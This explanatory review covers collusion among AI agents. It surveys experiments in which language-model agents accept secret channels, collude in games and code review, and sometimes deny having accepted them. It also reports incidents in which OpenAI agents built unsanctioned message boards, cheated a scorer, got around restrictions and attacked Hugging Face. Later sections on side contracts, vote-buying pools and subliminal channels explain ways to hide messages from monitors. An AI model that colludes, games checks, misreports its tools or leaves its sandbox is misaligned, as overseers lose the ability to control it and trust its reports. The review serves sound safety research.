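The channel raised the pair's advantage in 11 of the 19 models tested (57.89 percent) and raised the judge's score by at least one point in 2 (10.53 percent). This resembles hidden collusion, in which the pair benefits while its messages seem harmless, but the increases in advantage could be due to chance. Any increase counted, however small. If the channel had no effect and increases were as likely as decreases, 11 or more of the 19 models would still show an increase about a third of the time.

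The significance tests that Nakamura and colleagues ran suggest the opposite pattern. Averaged over all models, the pair's advantage rose by 0.31 (interval −0.52 to 1.19), and an increase this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.248). The judge's score rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The channel therefore reliably changed what the agents wrote, but the tests did not show that it changed what they gained. In an appendix, the researchers accordingly call the behaviour mainly attempted collusion, although they write in the abstract that most models show a propensity to collude.

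Even the change in the messages may be innocent. On the simplest of the judge's three scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In a published example from a pair without collusive instructions, one agent claims a poster task and, as a helpful colleague might, suggests that the other choose something else to avoid duplicates.

One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a significant gain when the researchers extended its test from 10 to 50 random starting points. Its pairs' advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers chose this model because its effect was large in the first test, so the estimate is probably too high. They describe the result as exploratory.

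A more basic problem is that the pair received both secrecy and an extra opportunity to talk. Two agents that can talk more should find it easier to stay out of each other's way, even if everyone can listen. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate the two effects. It would help to add a control group in which the pair had a second channel of the same size that everyone could read.

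Explicit instructions had a clearer effect. When the prompt told the pair to maximise its joint reward, its advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the judge's score rose by at least one point in 15 as well. Some pairs still failed; agents running on Kimi K2, for example, planned to collude but then passed over better available tasks, even when they could choose first. In a hospital setting, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than pairs of department agents, which had few useful actions.

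The researchers also tested two countermeasures. In the first, a monitor read the private messages of pairs instructed to collude and reported any coordination on the public board. Over 40 matched runs with GPT-5.4-mini, this cut the pair's advantage from 3.799 to 0.417 (p = 0.014). The monitor needed access to every private message. It was also instructed to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, even if the messages didn't mention other agents, so it would probably flag many honest pairs too.

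In the test of the second countermeasure, colluding agents spread a false claim that a colleague was away all week. The researchers left the private channel unchanged and gave everyone an unalterable record of the colleague's real availability. The number of agents that believed the claim fell from 8 of 40 to 0 of 40, although the colluders kept spreading it at about the same rate. This defence works only for claims that a trustworthy record covers, but it does not require anyone to read private messages.

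### Accepting a channel and using it

Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether agents would accept a private channel when they could refuse it. Their main setting was Liar's Bar, a game in which four players put cards face down and may lie about them. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. One agent is offered a private channel that the prompt describes as secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepts, it names a partner, and the channel opens only if the partner separately agrees.

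Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98 percent of these offers, and they were equally willing to accept a second tool that gave the pair private strategic hints. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time. But both accepted the same channel when a neutral description called it private and exclusive without calling it unfair or mentioning a fight against other players. Most of the newer models that Zeng and Rudzicz added later reacted similarly:

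| Model | Accepted channel described as secret and unfair | Accepted channel with neutral description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% |

The two models that had refused accepted harmless analysis and advice tools offered in the same neutral style at most 37 percent of the time, so they did not simply accept anything that sounded neutral. Wording could also reduce acceptance. When the offer raised ethical concerns, none of the eight larger models in the original twelve accepted either tool more than 16 percent of the time.

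Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer throughout. This is reasonable for the unfair offer but less obvious for the neutral one, because private messages have many honest uses and nothing in the offer indicates that they would leave anyone worse off. The models may have relied on the description to determine whether the channel was legitimate. That would still be a weakness, since anyone who supplies a harmful tool can leave out the word "unfair". Some models may also have read the original offer as permission, because it included a statement that the game's designer had provided the tool. Without this statement, acceptance fell from 100 to 52 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 100 to 0 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, but most models accepted as often as before.

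GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a channel, but a channel opened only 30 percent of the time because GPT-4.1 usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner and Claude refused. One agent that consistently refuses can therefore prevent many alliances, at least while the others keep asking it.

Only four small open-weight models went on to play using the tools: Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The experiment therefore shows what the larger models would accept, but not how they would use it.

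The small models did use the channel. In Liar's Bar, the partners' rate of challenging other players' claims fell from 97.6 to 30.7 percent, and their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game. The other players averaged 3.06 points, compared with 3.89 in games without the tools. Of 1,869 private messages, 79.6 percent shared information about the sender's cards and 73.7 percent contained a promise not to challenge the partner. The agents were pooling information and settling on a plan, and in theory a private channel helps with both.

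Results differed in a second game, Cleanup, in which players collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Players can also freeze a neighbour for five steps. After the channel opened, the partners' average score did not change significantly (6.79 before, 5.87 after), but the other players' score fell from 5.54 to 0.32. Zeng and Rudzicz still count this as collusion because the partners' cumulative scores rose above those in comparable games without a channel. They repeated each set of games with only three random seeds, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

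In a further test, the researchers asked four newer models to report publicly whether they had accepted a tool. When the observer could check the record, the models almost always told the truth. When the observer would see only the report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied having accepted a secret tool, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 sometimes did, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Claude Sonnet 5 often denied accepting fair tools as well, so its denials do not show that it was specifically hiding collusion. Still, an agent's own report is poor evidence of whether it has a private channel.

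### Collusion after the reward has gone

In some experiments with people, firms kept their prices high after they could no longer talk. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) looked for similar persistence in pairs of agents that check each other's code. An agent may approve its partner's work only if it has seen the complete log of the partner's tests. But the channel between them carries two rounds of 200 characters, and the logs are at least 2,000 characters long, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. The reward encourages agents to approve anyway, because it depends on whether the verdict matches the correctness of the work, and approving usually earns a higher reward. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents approve.

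Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and then continued from the same point under different conditions. This makes the comparisons fairly clean, because each history serves as its own control. There were 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents approved:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
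|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for approving | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs of agents started colluding only if they received a reward, but their memory kept the collusion going. For GPT-6-Luna, the fall from 83 to 56 percent varied too much across histories to rule out chance (p = 0.11). Removing only part of the memory, such as the private notes or the past chat, usually did not end the collusion.

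Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a copy that had no memory. When the reward was stopped, the remaining agent still approved unverified work in 73, 99 and 56 percent of its verdicts for the three models, in the table's order. The new agent never did, so no pair colluded. When the reward continued, the new agent learned to approve unverified work, and collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. Pairs of two new agents colluded that quickly in only 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. All the DeepSeek pairs colluded within five episodes, whether one or both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the new agent came from a different model family.

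Of the remedies that left the agents' memory intact, making the rule possible to follow worked best. After the agents learned that complete logs could now pass through the channel, Cahyono gave them faulty work to check. They approved it in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases, about as rarely as agents with no memory.

This result also limits what the study shows about conspiracies. The agents had worked under a rule that nobody could satisfy, and they had learned from experience that a summary was good enough. Two employees could reach that conclusion separately. GPT-6-Luna formed no explicit agreements to break the rule, yet its pairs colluded in most episodes while the reward continued.

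Cahyono ran two pilots to extend the test to markets, but neither was usable. Fresh sellers did not start out competitive, so Cahyono could not tell persistent collusion from their ordinary behaviour. Wiping memory might also achieve less in a market, because many markets publish past trades, and a seller that remembers nothing could read the collusive price there and match it.

### Channels that nobody had provided

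In all these experiments the researchers supplied the channel, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents found one themselves, an unsanctioned message board that they shared. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit security flaws, and each was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported on the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after six days at OpenAI's offices.

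Greenblatt (2026) reports about 1,200 agents from 7 to 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a method of cheating that worked throughout the test. They then worked together for several days on ways to make the automated scorer accept it. Santos Paulo (2026), in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*, counts 1,206 agents and more than 70,000 messages, or nearly 60 per agent. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At least one agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) mentions "thousands" of agents, which is more than the investigators found.

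According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators inferred that the agents carried out the attack to understand how the scorer worked. They also found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so even the agents' own records do not always show what the agents did.

The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. But David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Santos Paulo that the investigators had only limited access and a "very tightly bracketed" scope. The numbers of agents and messages are probably more reliable than any conclusion about what lay outside that scope.

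Other agents had already used a public website in a similar way in May and June. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki that had seen only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were answering series of timed questions by looking things up on the web, and were supposed to read websites but not write to them. On the wiki they asked each other for answers, pooled their results and exchanged ways around their restrictions. On 20 June, one agent posted a workaround, and 14 minutes later another claimed it had worked. When an agent noticed that the administrator was deleting pages, it made a backup.

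Most of the posts are public, so anyone can check what the agents wrote. Much of the rest is inference:

- The posters called themselves OpenAI agents, and the collusion.wiki team thinks they were. It has not seen their private reasoning and does not know whether they were in training or in a test.
- The team believes that OpenAI discovered the posts. Visits from OpenAI-related addresses began on 21 June, and the posting stopped abruptly the next day, apart from a few edits in early July.
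- It thinks that these agents were probably a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

The final reports by OpenAI and METR do not explicitly mention the wiki.

Both boards were side channels, but neither relied on strong secrecy. Anyone could have read the wiki, and OpenAI could evidently recover the Hugging Face group's messages, since investigators studied them afterwards. Banning encryption would have made no difference in either case. The agents went undisturbed for so long mainly because nobody was paying attention, or those who noticed something did not recognise its importance. According to the collusion.wiki timeline, which draws on OpenAI's report, a security alert flagged unusual network activity on 27 June. The responders traced it to tests and decided the run could continue. The attack on Hugging Face came about two weeks later.

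### Capacity, willingness and effect

The incidents are the best evidence that agents can coordinate through private channels. Hundreds of agents divided work and built on each other's results for days, over a channel they had to find for themselves. Even the small models in Liar's Bar managed a simple pact. The Kimi K2 pairs show that a model can discuss a plan and still fail to carry it out.

An agent's willingness to use a private channel or break a rule seems to depend more on the situation than on a fixed trait of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a channel every time under one description and accepted it every time under another, and Cahyono's pairs broke a rule only after they had learned to do so from a reward. A developer therefore cannot infer from one refusal that a model will refuse the same channel in another situation.

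There is much less evidence about what effect the channels had. Of the experiments that gave agents a channel without telling them to collude, only Liar's Bar produced a large and clear gain for the colluders. A pact is unusually valuable in that game because only the next player can challenge a lie, so a partner in that seat who stays silent offers complete protection. Sellers in the double auction still had to find buyers, and the pairs in COLOSSEUM's teams already shared most of their interests with their teammates. The value of a channel probably depends more on what two agents can achieve together under the rules than on the channel itself.

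None of these studies isolates the effect of secrecy. The closest comparisons are the double auction and COLOSSEUM, where an overseer and a monitor, respectively, began reading the agents' messages. Prices or advantages fell in both cases, but the overseer came with a threat to revoke licences, and the monitor published what it found. Nobody has yet tested how these agents behave when someone reads their messages and does nothing. The agents in these cases also had no way to make binding promises, so an agent that broke one would have lost only the value of any future cooperation.

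## Side contracts that change a public mechanism

None of those agents had an enforceable side contract. Bidders who have one can change the result of an auction while obeying all its published rules.

### A ring in a procurement auction

A buyer needs a batch of machine parts and asks three sellers for bids. Making the batch would cost them 60, 70 and 90. The lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. Under this rule, each seller acting alone does best by bidding its true cost, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives if it wins. If all three do so, the first seller wins, receives 70 and earns a profit of 10.

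Now suppose the first two sellers secretly agree that the second will bid 90. The first seller still wins, but it receives 90 and passes 10 on to the second.

| | Honest bids | Secret agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 70 | 90 |
| First seller's profit | 10 | 20 |
| Second seller's profit | 0 | 10 |
| Third seller's profit | 0 | 0 |

Each member of the ring gains 10, and the buyer loses 20. An auditor who checked the bids, the winner and the payment would find nothing wrong. The contract even went to the cheapest producer. Only the second seller's true cost would reveal the ring, and the auditor does not know that cost.

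The second seller has no reason to break the agreement, because it loses the auction whether it bids 70 or 90. To win, it would have to bid below 60 and accept 60 for goods that cost it 70. Only the first seller's promise to pay 10 needs enforcing. *Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (Zhang, Park and Wu, 2026) describes the same weakness in ordinary second-price auctions, where a losing bidder can raise what the winner pays at no cost to itself. The usual test of a good auction, that nobody gains by bidding untruthfully, does not rule this out.

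The ring is harder to sustain if the winner receives its own bid. Without the ring, the first seller would bid about 70, just low enough to keep the second out. To get a price near 90, the first seller must bid 89 and rely on the second to stay out. But the second could bid 88, win and earn 18. If it would otherwise receive 10 for keeping the agreement, it gains 8 by cheating, so the ring needs an enforceable penalty above 8. If the first seller has already paid the 10 and cannot recover it, the penalty must exceed 18.

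Without a penalty, a bigger side payment gains the first seller little. If the first seller bids *b*, the second can earn *b* − 71 by bidding one less, so it will stay out only if it receives at least that much. The first seller's profit is then at most (*b* − 60) − (*b* − 71) = 11 at any price, compared with about 10 under honest competition. With an enforceable penalty of 9, the first seller can bid 89, pay the second 10 and keep 19. The pay-as-bid rule therefore protects the buyer only if the sellers cannot enforce such a penalty. A smart contract that holds a deposit from the second seller and reads the published bids would be enough to enforce one.

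### Which games survive side contracts

A designer would like to know in advance whether side contracts can change a mechanism's outcome. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, call a game side contract resilient if such contracts cannot change its outcome. For games in which players move in turn, they first look for equilibria without side contracts in which no player relies on a threat it would not want to carry out when the time came. They then let the players, one after another, deploy smart contracts that fix their later moves and can respond to one another.

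Let *G* be the original game, and let $C_P(G)$ be the game in which the players on a list *P* first deploy contracts in that order. *G* is side contract *k*-resilient if

$$C_P(G) \cong G \quad \text{for every list } P \text{ of } k \text{ distinct players},$$

where ≅ means that every equilibrium of either game has a counterpart in the other with the same payoffs for everyone. The game is fully resilient if this holds when *k* is the total number of players. The condition covers every order because the player that commits first usually has an advantage, and on a blockchain nobody can be sure who that will be.

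In a simple example of failure, one player holds a coin and can give it to another, who then decides whether to set off a nuclear weapon. Without contracts, the first player keeps the coin because the second player's threat to set off the weapon isn't credible. But if the second player has deployed a contract that sets off the weapon unless the coin arrives, the first player hands over the coin.

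Resilience is easy to check in a game with two players who can see all earlier moves. A program works backwards from the end of the game and lists, at each point, the outcomes that the player with the first contract can bring about. At an end point, the list contains only that outcome. Where the other player chooses between two branches, the contract holder can obtain an outcome on one branch if it can threaten that player with a worse one on the other. Where the contract holder chooses, it can obtain any outcome on either branch's list, and it can use those outcomes as threats to reach others further down. It then picks its favourite outcome from the list for the start of the game. The designer runs the program twice, once with each player holding the first contract, and compares the results with the original equilibrium. The running time grows with the square of the size of the game.

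There is probably no efficient general way to test whether a game with more than two players is resilient to side contracts. Landis and Schwartzbach support this by building a logical circuit into a game with three players who cannot see all of each other's moves. One player can profit from a side contract exactly when some combination of inputs makes the circuit output "true". A fast test for resilience would therefore also determine quickly whether such a combination exists, a standard problem for which nobody has found a fast general method. A simple contract may still be enough to break a complicated mechanism whose safety its designer cannot check.

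The definition separates two similar published smart contracts that let strangers trade. The first is for digital goods. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the file, and both sides pay deposits. If the buyer rejects the file, the contract compares it with the fingerprint. If they match, the buyer still pays the price and loses its deposit.

Suppose the price is 50, the file is worth 80 to the buyer, and the deposit is 20. An honest sale gives the buyer a gain of 30. The seller then commits to sending a useless file unless the buyer commits to rejecting a good one. The buyer does better by complying, because falsely rejecting a good file leaves it with 80 − 50 − 20 = 10, while refusing to commit leaves it with nothing.

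This attack is weaker than it sounds, because the seller receives 50 either way. It works only because Landis and Schwartzbach assume that a player who is indifferent between two outcomes chooses the one that hurts others. With these numbers, a deposit above 30 would also prevent it, although they note that in the contract's full version the seller can make the threat whatever the deposit. The attack also requires a buyer that can bind itself to a promise. Otherwise the buyer would accept the file once it arrived, and the seller could do nothing about it.

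The second sales contract uses an arbiter instead of a fingerprint, and the arbiter sometimes makes mistakes. A seller who used a threat to force the buyer to complain falsely would risk a ruling in the buyer's favour, so the seller has no reason to make the threat. Landis and Schwartzbach conclude that this contract is fully resilient if the deposits and the arbiter's error rate stay within certain limits.

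Several sellers do not necessarily protect a buyer either. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) analyses a game with two or more vendors and a buyer who loses by waiting. The first vendor can commit to a strategy that depends on the other vendors' commitments, and it then sells at a price equal to what the good is worth to the buyer.

### An auction that becomes a lottery

Blockchains add transactions in blocks of limited size, and users bid for space in the next block. The operator who assembles a block, traditionally called a miner, chooses its transactions and collects the fees. Landis and Schwartzbach show how a single user's contract can eliminate almost all of these fees.

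Suppose three users compete for two slots in a block, and they value a slot at 100, 80 and 60 respectively. Winners pay their own bids. In an ordinary auction, the top two users bid just over 60 and win. Now the first user deploys a contract that bids two cents if both of the others commit to bidding one cent, and otherwise bids just over 60. If the others agree, the first user gets one slot and the other two users have equal chances of getting the remaining slot.

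| | Ordinary auction | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of user who values a slot at 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Gain of user who values a slot at 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Gain of user who values a slot at 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Miner's revenue | 120 | almost 0 |

Both of the others do better by accepting. The miner loses 120, and the total value falls from 180 to 170 because a slot sometimes goes to the user who values it at 60 instead of 80. The second user would have refused if the lowest value had been 30, since it would then have gained 50 in the ordinary auction.

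The attack therefore needs values that are fairly close together. With more users, the first one can bring in those with the highest values by promising them free slots as well. Suppose *n* users compete for *m* slots and *k* of them get free slots. Without a minimum fee, the attack works if

$$\frac{k\text{-th highest value}}{\text{highest value that would lose the ordinary auction}} < \frac{n-k}{n-m}.$$

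For 150 users, 100 slots and 10 free slots, the limit is 140/50 = 2.8. A minimum fee paid to nobody, which Ethereum uses, limits the attack to the part of the bids above that fee but does not prevent it.

Landis and Schwartzbach write that everyone except the miner benefits, but this depends on who commits first. In one of their examples, three users have values in the proportion 25, 50 and 75. The user with the lowest value commits first and threatens to bid above its own value, which would hurt the other two. They accept the lottery, and the gain of the user with the highest value falls from 50 to 37.5.

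The contract also faces practical obstacles. The analysis assumes that users know each other's values. Publishing the contract takes up about as much space as the transaction it is meant to help, unless it serves many blocks or runs on a cheaper blockchain. Users can also defeat the contract if enough of them commit first to ignoring such offers. Sun and colleagues expect AI agents to compete to commit first, for example by flooding the network to keep other agents' commitments from arriving.

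The users in this attack do not need to know or trust each other, because they can all read the contract. The attack works only with three or more players, according to a follow-up study, *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023).

### When the auctioneer joins in

In the procurement example the buyer was the victim, but it could also join a ring. It could ask the second seller to bid 61, cutting the price from 70 to 61, and share the saving of 9 with that seller. Research on blockchain fees concentrates on such agreements between the auctioneer and bidders. Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, explain that large miners are well known and easy to approach, while users come and go and have trouble finding each other. Automated agents may have less trouble, since they can search for partners constantly.

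Roughgarden (2021), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, introduced a test for whether a mechanism is vulnerable to side contracts. A miner fully controls the contents of its block, can add fake bids at no cost, and can settle privately with users outside the protocol. Roughgarden calls a mechanism OCA-proof (for "off-chain agreement") if no private settlement can make the miner and users better off than they could be using the mechanism as intended.

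Two rules that Ethereum adopted together in August 2021 show how the test works. One sets a minimum fee, and the other destroys ("burns") the revenue from it. Either rule alone would invite private deals:

- If an auction burned every fee but had no minimum, a user about to bid 50 could bid almost nothing and privately pay the miner 25. Both would gain about 25 at the expense of the protocol.
- If a minimum fee of 50 went to the miner, a user who valued a slot at only 30 could pay the fee and privately get 30 back. The user would gain 10 and the miner 20.

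The user must pay the minimum fee, and the miner cannot refund it because the miner never receives it. Roughgarden proves that Ethereum's mechanism is proof against off-chain agreements (OCA-proof). Importantly, the protocol calculates the minimum from earlier blocks, so the current miner cannot influence it.

Roughgarden's other two requirements are that users do best by bidding straightforwardly and that the miner does best by running the auction as intended. Ethereum's mechanism meets both except when demand suddenly jumps. Then the block can't fit everyone willing to pay the minimum fee, so users have to outbid each other with tips, as in a pay-as-bid auction.

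Chung and Shi proved that no better design can close this gap under a stricter test of collusion. Their result applies to any mechanism, with or without randomness and burning, under these conditions:

- Each block has room for a limited number of transactions.
- A single number, the user's value for a slot, describes what each user wants.
- Whatever the others bid, each user does best by bidding its true value.
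- The miner and any one user cannot increase their joint profit by deviating from the rules.

The only mechanism that satisfies all four is one that never gives anyone a slot.

The proof first shows that the miner's revenue must be zero. For truthful bidding to be optimal, each user must face a threshold set by the other bids, winning and paying the threshold if it bids more and losing if it bids less. If a user could change the miner's revenue without crossing its threshold, the two would agree on whichever bid brought in more, so revenue must stay constant on each side of the threshold. Revenue also cannot rise at the threshold. If it were 5 higher just above the threshold, a user whose value was 1 below the threshold could bid above it, lose 1 and earn the miner 5. A similar argument rules out a drop, so no single bid affects revenue. If all users lower their bids to zero, one after another,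 revenue never changes, and since nobody pays anything at the end, it must have been zero from the start.

The limited block space then rules out the remaining mechanisms. Suppose a user bidding 50 wins a slot in some auction. Now add users who each value a slot at 51, enough that the block cannot hold them all. At least one of them, D, loses. D can instead bid 50, and the miner can run the auction with D in place of the original winner and ignore the other new users. D then wins, pays at most 50 and gains at least 1. The miner loses nothing because its revenue is always zero, so the two jointly gain by breaking the rules. Chung and Shi reach the same conclusion for randomised mechanisms by a longer argument.

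When block space is sufficient, a fixed price that the protocol burns satisfies both the truthfulness and the collusion requirement, so the theorem does not mean that collusion affects every block. Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024), in *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, counted 5,840 full blocks among 256,595 on Ethereum in early 2024, or about 2.3 percent. But users compete hardest for space in these full blocks, and private deals are worth the most there.

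### Asking for less

Researchers later looked for a weaker requirement that a useful mechanism could meet. One option is to consider only deals that include the miner and all users, as Roughgarden's test does. This rules out theft from the protocol but allows a small group to profit at other users' expense. Chung and colleagues show that when space is limited, no mechanism with truthful bidding can meet even this weaker requirement while also ensuring that users and miners each do best by following the rules. A mechanism in which users do not bid their true values can meet all three requirements, but the only example they give is contrived.

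Chung and Shi's own solution is to count a cost that their theorem leaves out. On some blockchains, users cannot withdraw a bid once they have sent it, so a fake or inflated bid that fails in one block may win in a later one, and the cheat then has to pay. They design an auction for the case where this expected cost is a fraction γ of the worst case. The auction takes the *k* highest bids and randomly picks γ*k*/*c* of them, rounded down, as winners, where *c* is the largest number of users that might collude with the miner. Protecting against larger groups therefore means serving fewer users. If γ is one half and *c* is 5, only 10 of the 100 highest bidders win.

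Gafni (2025), in *A Small Collusion is All You Need*, found that if a mechanism handles ties consistently and resists collusion between the miner and any two users, it also resists collusion between the miner and any larger number of users. A designer therefore needs to check only small groups. However, the result also means that if a large group can exploit a mechanism that handles ties consistently, some group of at most three can too, and a small group is easier to arrange and conceal.

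Zhang and colleagues would let a coalition profit as long as no honest participant loses. If a single miner controls the block, even this standard cannot be combined with truthful bidding, honest mining and positive revenue for the miner, though any three of the four are possible. All four become possible if at least three miners jointly compute the result by a cryptographic method and fewer than half are dishonest. The dishonest miners can then add fake bids but cannot drop honest ones or alter the result. The mechanism must also use randomness. The standard protects bidders but not the auctioneer's revenue from bidders, so it would not prevent the procurement ring.

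### Who has to see the commitment

The procurement ring must stay hidden from the buyer, whereas the lottery contract is useless unless the other users can read it.

A threat changes behaviour only if its target knows about it. In the coin example, if the player with the coin cannot see the contract, that player keeps the coin, the weapon goes off, and the contract only does damage. The other player would foresee this and not deploy the contract. Just announcing a contract would be cheap talk.

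Even a slightly unreliable view of the contract can weaken the threat. Suppose deploying the contract has a small cost, and the player with the coin receives a report on whether it was deployed that is correct 99 percent of the time. If that player were certain that the contract had been deployed, it would dismiss a contrary report as an error and hand over the coin anyway. The other player could then skip deployment, save the cost and still get the coin, so this certainty is not stable. The threat can still have some effect if the other player deploys the contract only some of the time, because the reports then carry information.

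Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2024), in *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, show that a miner can profit under Ethereum's fee rules by publicly threatening to exclude every transaction whose sender does not privately pay it an entry fee. Suppose the protocol burns a fixed price of 20 per transaction, the entry fee is 5, and three users value a slot at 22, 30 and 40. Only the last two will pay the total of 25, so the miner earns 10 instead of nothing. The miner loses no revenue by carrying out the threat, because the protocol would have burned the price paid by the excluded users.

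An agreement among insiders changes their own behaviour, so only they need to know about it, and secrecy prevents outsiders from responding. A buyer that knew about the procurement ring could refuse to pay more than 75, and the ring would raise the price by only 5. A buyer that only suspected a ring might set the same limit, but would risk getting no parts if every seller's cost turned out to be above 75. Outsiders may still guess that secret agreements are common, and their suspicion then hurts honest sellers too.

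Defences against the two dangers can conflict. Ganesh and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited space in each block, no useful fee mechanism can resist both public threats of this kind and secret agreements between a miner and a user while staying simple for both. Their follow-up, *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2025), distinguishes mechanisms that are safe against a miner bargaining with strangers from those that are safe against partners who trust each other and know each other's true values. A company that mines blocks and also submits its own customers' transactions is an example of the second kind of relationship.

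Encryption can help against the first danger. The miner has nothing to gain from a public threat in a second-price auction where users encrypt their bids and the miner sets a minimum price before anyone decrypts them. The 2025 study finds that without encryption or randomness, only fixed-price mechanisms work. Even these require unlimited space and prices based on information about demand from a source other than the miner.

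### Secret markets for votes

Private payments can also distort voting, the subject of the most elaborate proposal for a secret side contract. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that keeps its funds in a smart contract and votes on how to use them. Members usually have one vote for each token they own. DAOs held more than $17 billion in total in November 2023, according to *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023).

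Votes can be cheap to buy because a single vote seldom decides the result. Suppose a proposal would transfer $1 million from a DAO to an attacker, costing each of its 10,000 equal members $100. A member who thinks that one vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result loses only 10 cents on average by selling it. The attacker could offer $1 per vote, buy a majority of 5,001 for $5,001 and take the $1 million. Although each seller acts sensibly, each receives $1 and loses $100, ending up $99 poorer.

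Like C's secret promise in the deposit example, the attacker's offer needs something to enforce it. An ordinary smart contract can enforce it by paying automatically if and only if someone votes as directed. But everyone can then see the offer, so opponents can count the votes sold, outbid the attacker or move the funds.

A Dark DAO is meant to enforce the deal without this exposure. Austgen and colleagues quote its original definition, "a decentralized cartel that buys on-chain votes opaquely". Trusted hardware runs the program that checks votes and makes payments, so that members receive money if and only if they vote as directed, while outsiders cannot learn who has joined. The hardware therefore secures the bribe as a public deposit would secure an honest agreement, but out of public view. The pool also has to establish how each member voted, which a voting system may be able to prevent.

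Secrecy matters most when the attacker has to buy many votes. If a few members hold most of the tokens, the attacker can approach them individually. Austgen and colleagues argue that spreading tokens more widely makes individual bribes less effective but increases the risk of systematic vote buying, which needs an automatic way to deal with thousands of strangers. A vote-buying pool would let automated agents sell their owners' votes without meeting the buyer.

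There is good evidence that people buy votes, but much less that they do it through secret pools, called Dark DAOs. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, cites Paladin Lending as a protocol for buying votes that operates openly, and notes that vote buying also occurs among shareholders of traditional companies. It still describes vote buying in DAOs as a plausible future concern. Austgen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet demonstrated a fully working Dark DAO. They built two prototypes for voting on Ethereum, one easier to use but less secret than the other, and concluded that Dark DAOs were feasible but not a current threat, because voting power in most DAOs was still too concentrated.

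That assessment is nearly three years old, and a lack of known cases would be weak evidence that no secret pools exist. An open market for votes publishes its prices, but a secret pool that worked properly would leave only valid votes on the public record, just as the procurement ring leaves only valid bids.

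## Why secure protocols can carry hidden messages, and protocols that prevent it

Members of a ring usually have to talk before they can act together. If the official protocol, the fixed sequence of messages that an auction or vote requires, protects its users' privacy, they can normally hide messages in it. This is possible even when the designer tries to stop them by making every message public and allowing no other communication.

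### What a free choice can carry

In the prisoners' problem, which Simmons posed in 1983, the warden may forge letters, so the prisoners insist on a way to tell genuine letters from forgeries. The warden agrees on condition that he can still read every letter. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traces the idea to plans for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The host of the communication channel wants to check that a message contains only the agreed data, and the receiver wants to check that the host has not altered it.

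The sender can satisfy both by encrypting the data with a secret key and giving the host a key that only decrypts. Simmons shows how to hide one bit in this arrangement. Each message has two valid encryptions, and the sender uses one to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The host sees the same expected text after decrypting either one. Having two valid encryptions also makes forgery easier. If genuine messages consist of 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros, a forger who picks an encrypted message at random normally succeeds once in 65,536 attempts. The second encryption doubles the forger's chance to one in 32,768.

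Any protocol that leaves the sender a choice can carry hidden messages. If a sender may choose freely among $2^k$ acceptable messages, it can agree with a partner in advance on how to number them, and each choice then conveys *k* bits, the most that $2^k$ options allow. A message with 128 free bits can therefore carry up to 128 hidden bits, enough for 16 characters of text. A sender that cannot set the free bits directly can redraw its random numbers until the message begins with the right bits. Hiding *k* bits this way takes about $2^k$ attempts, so hiding ten bits is easy but hiding a hundred is infeasible.

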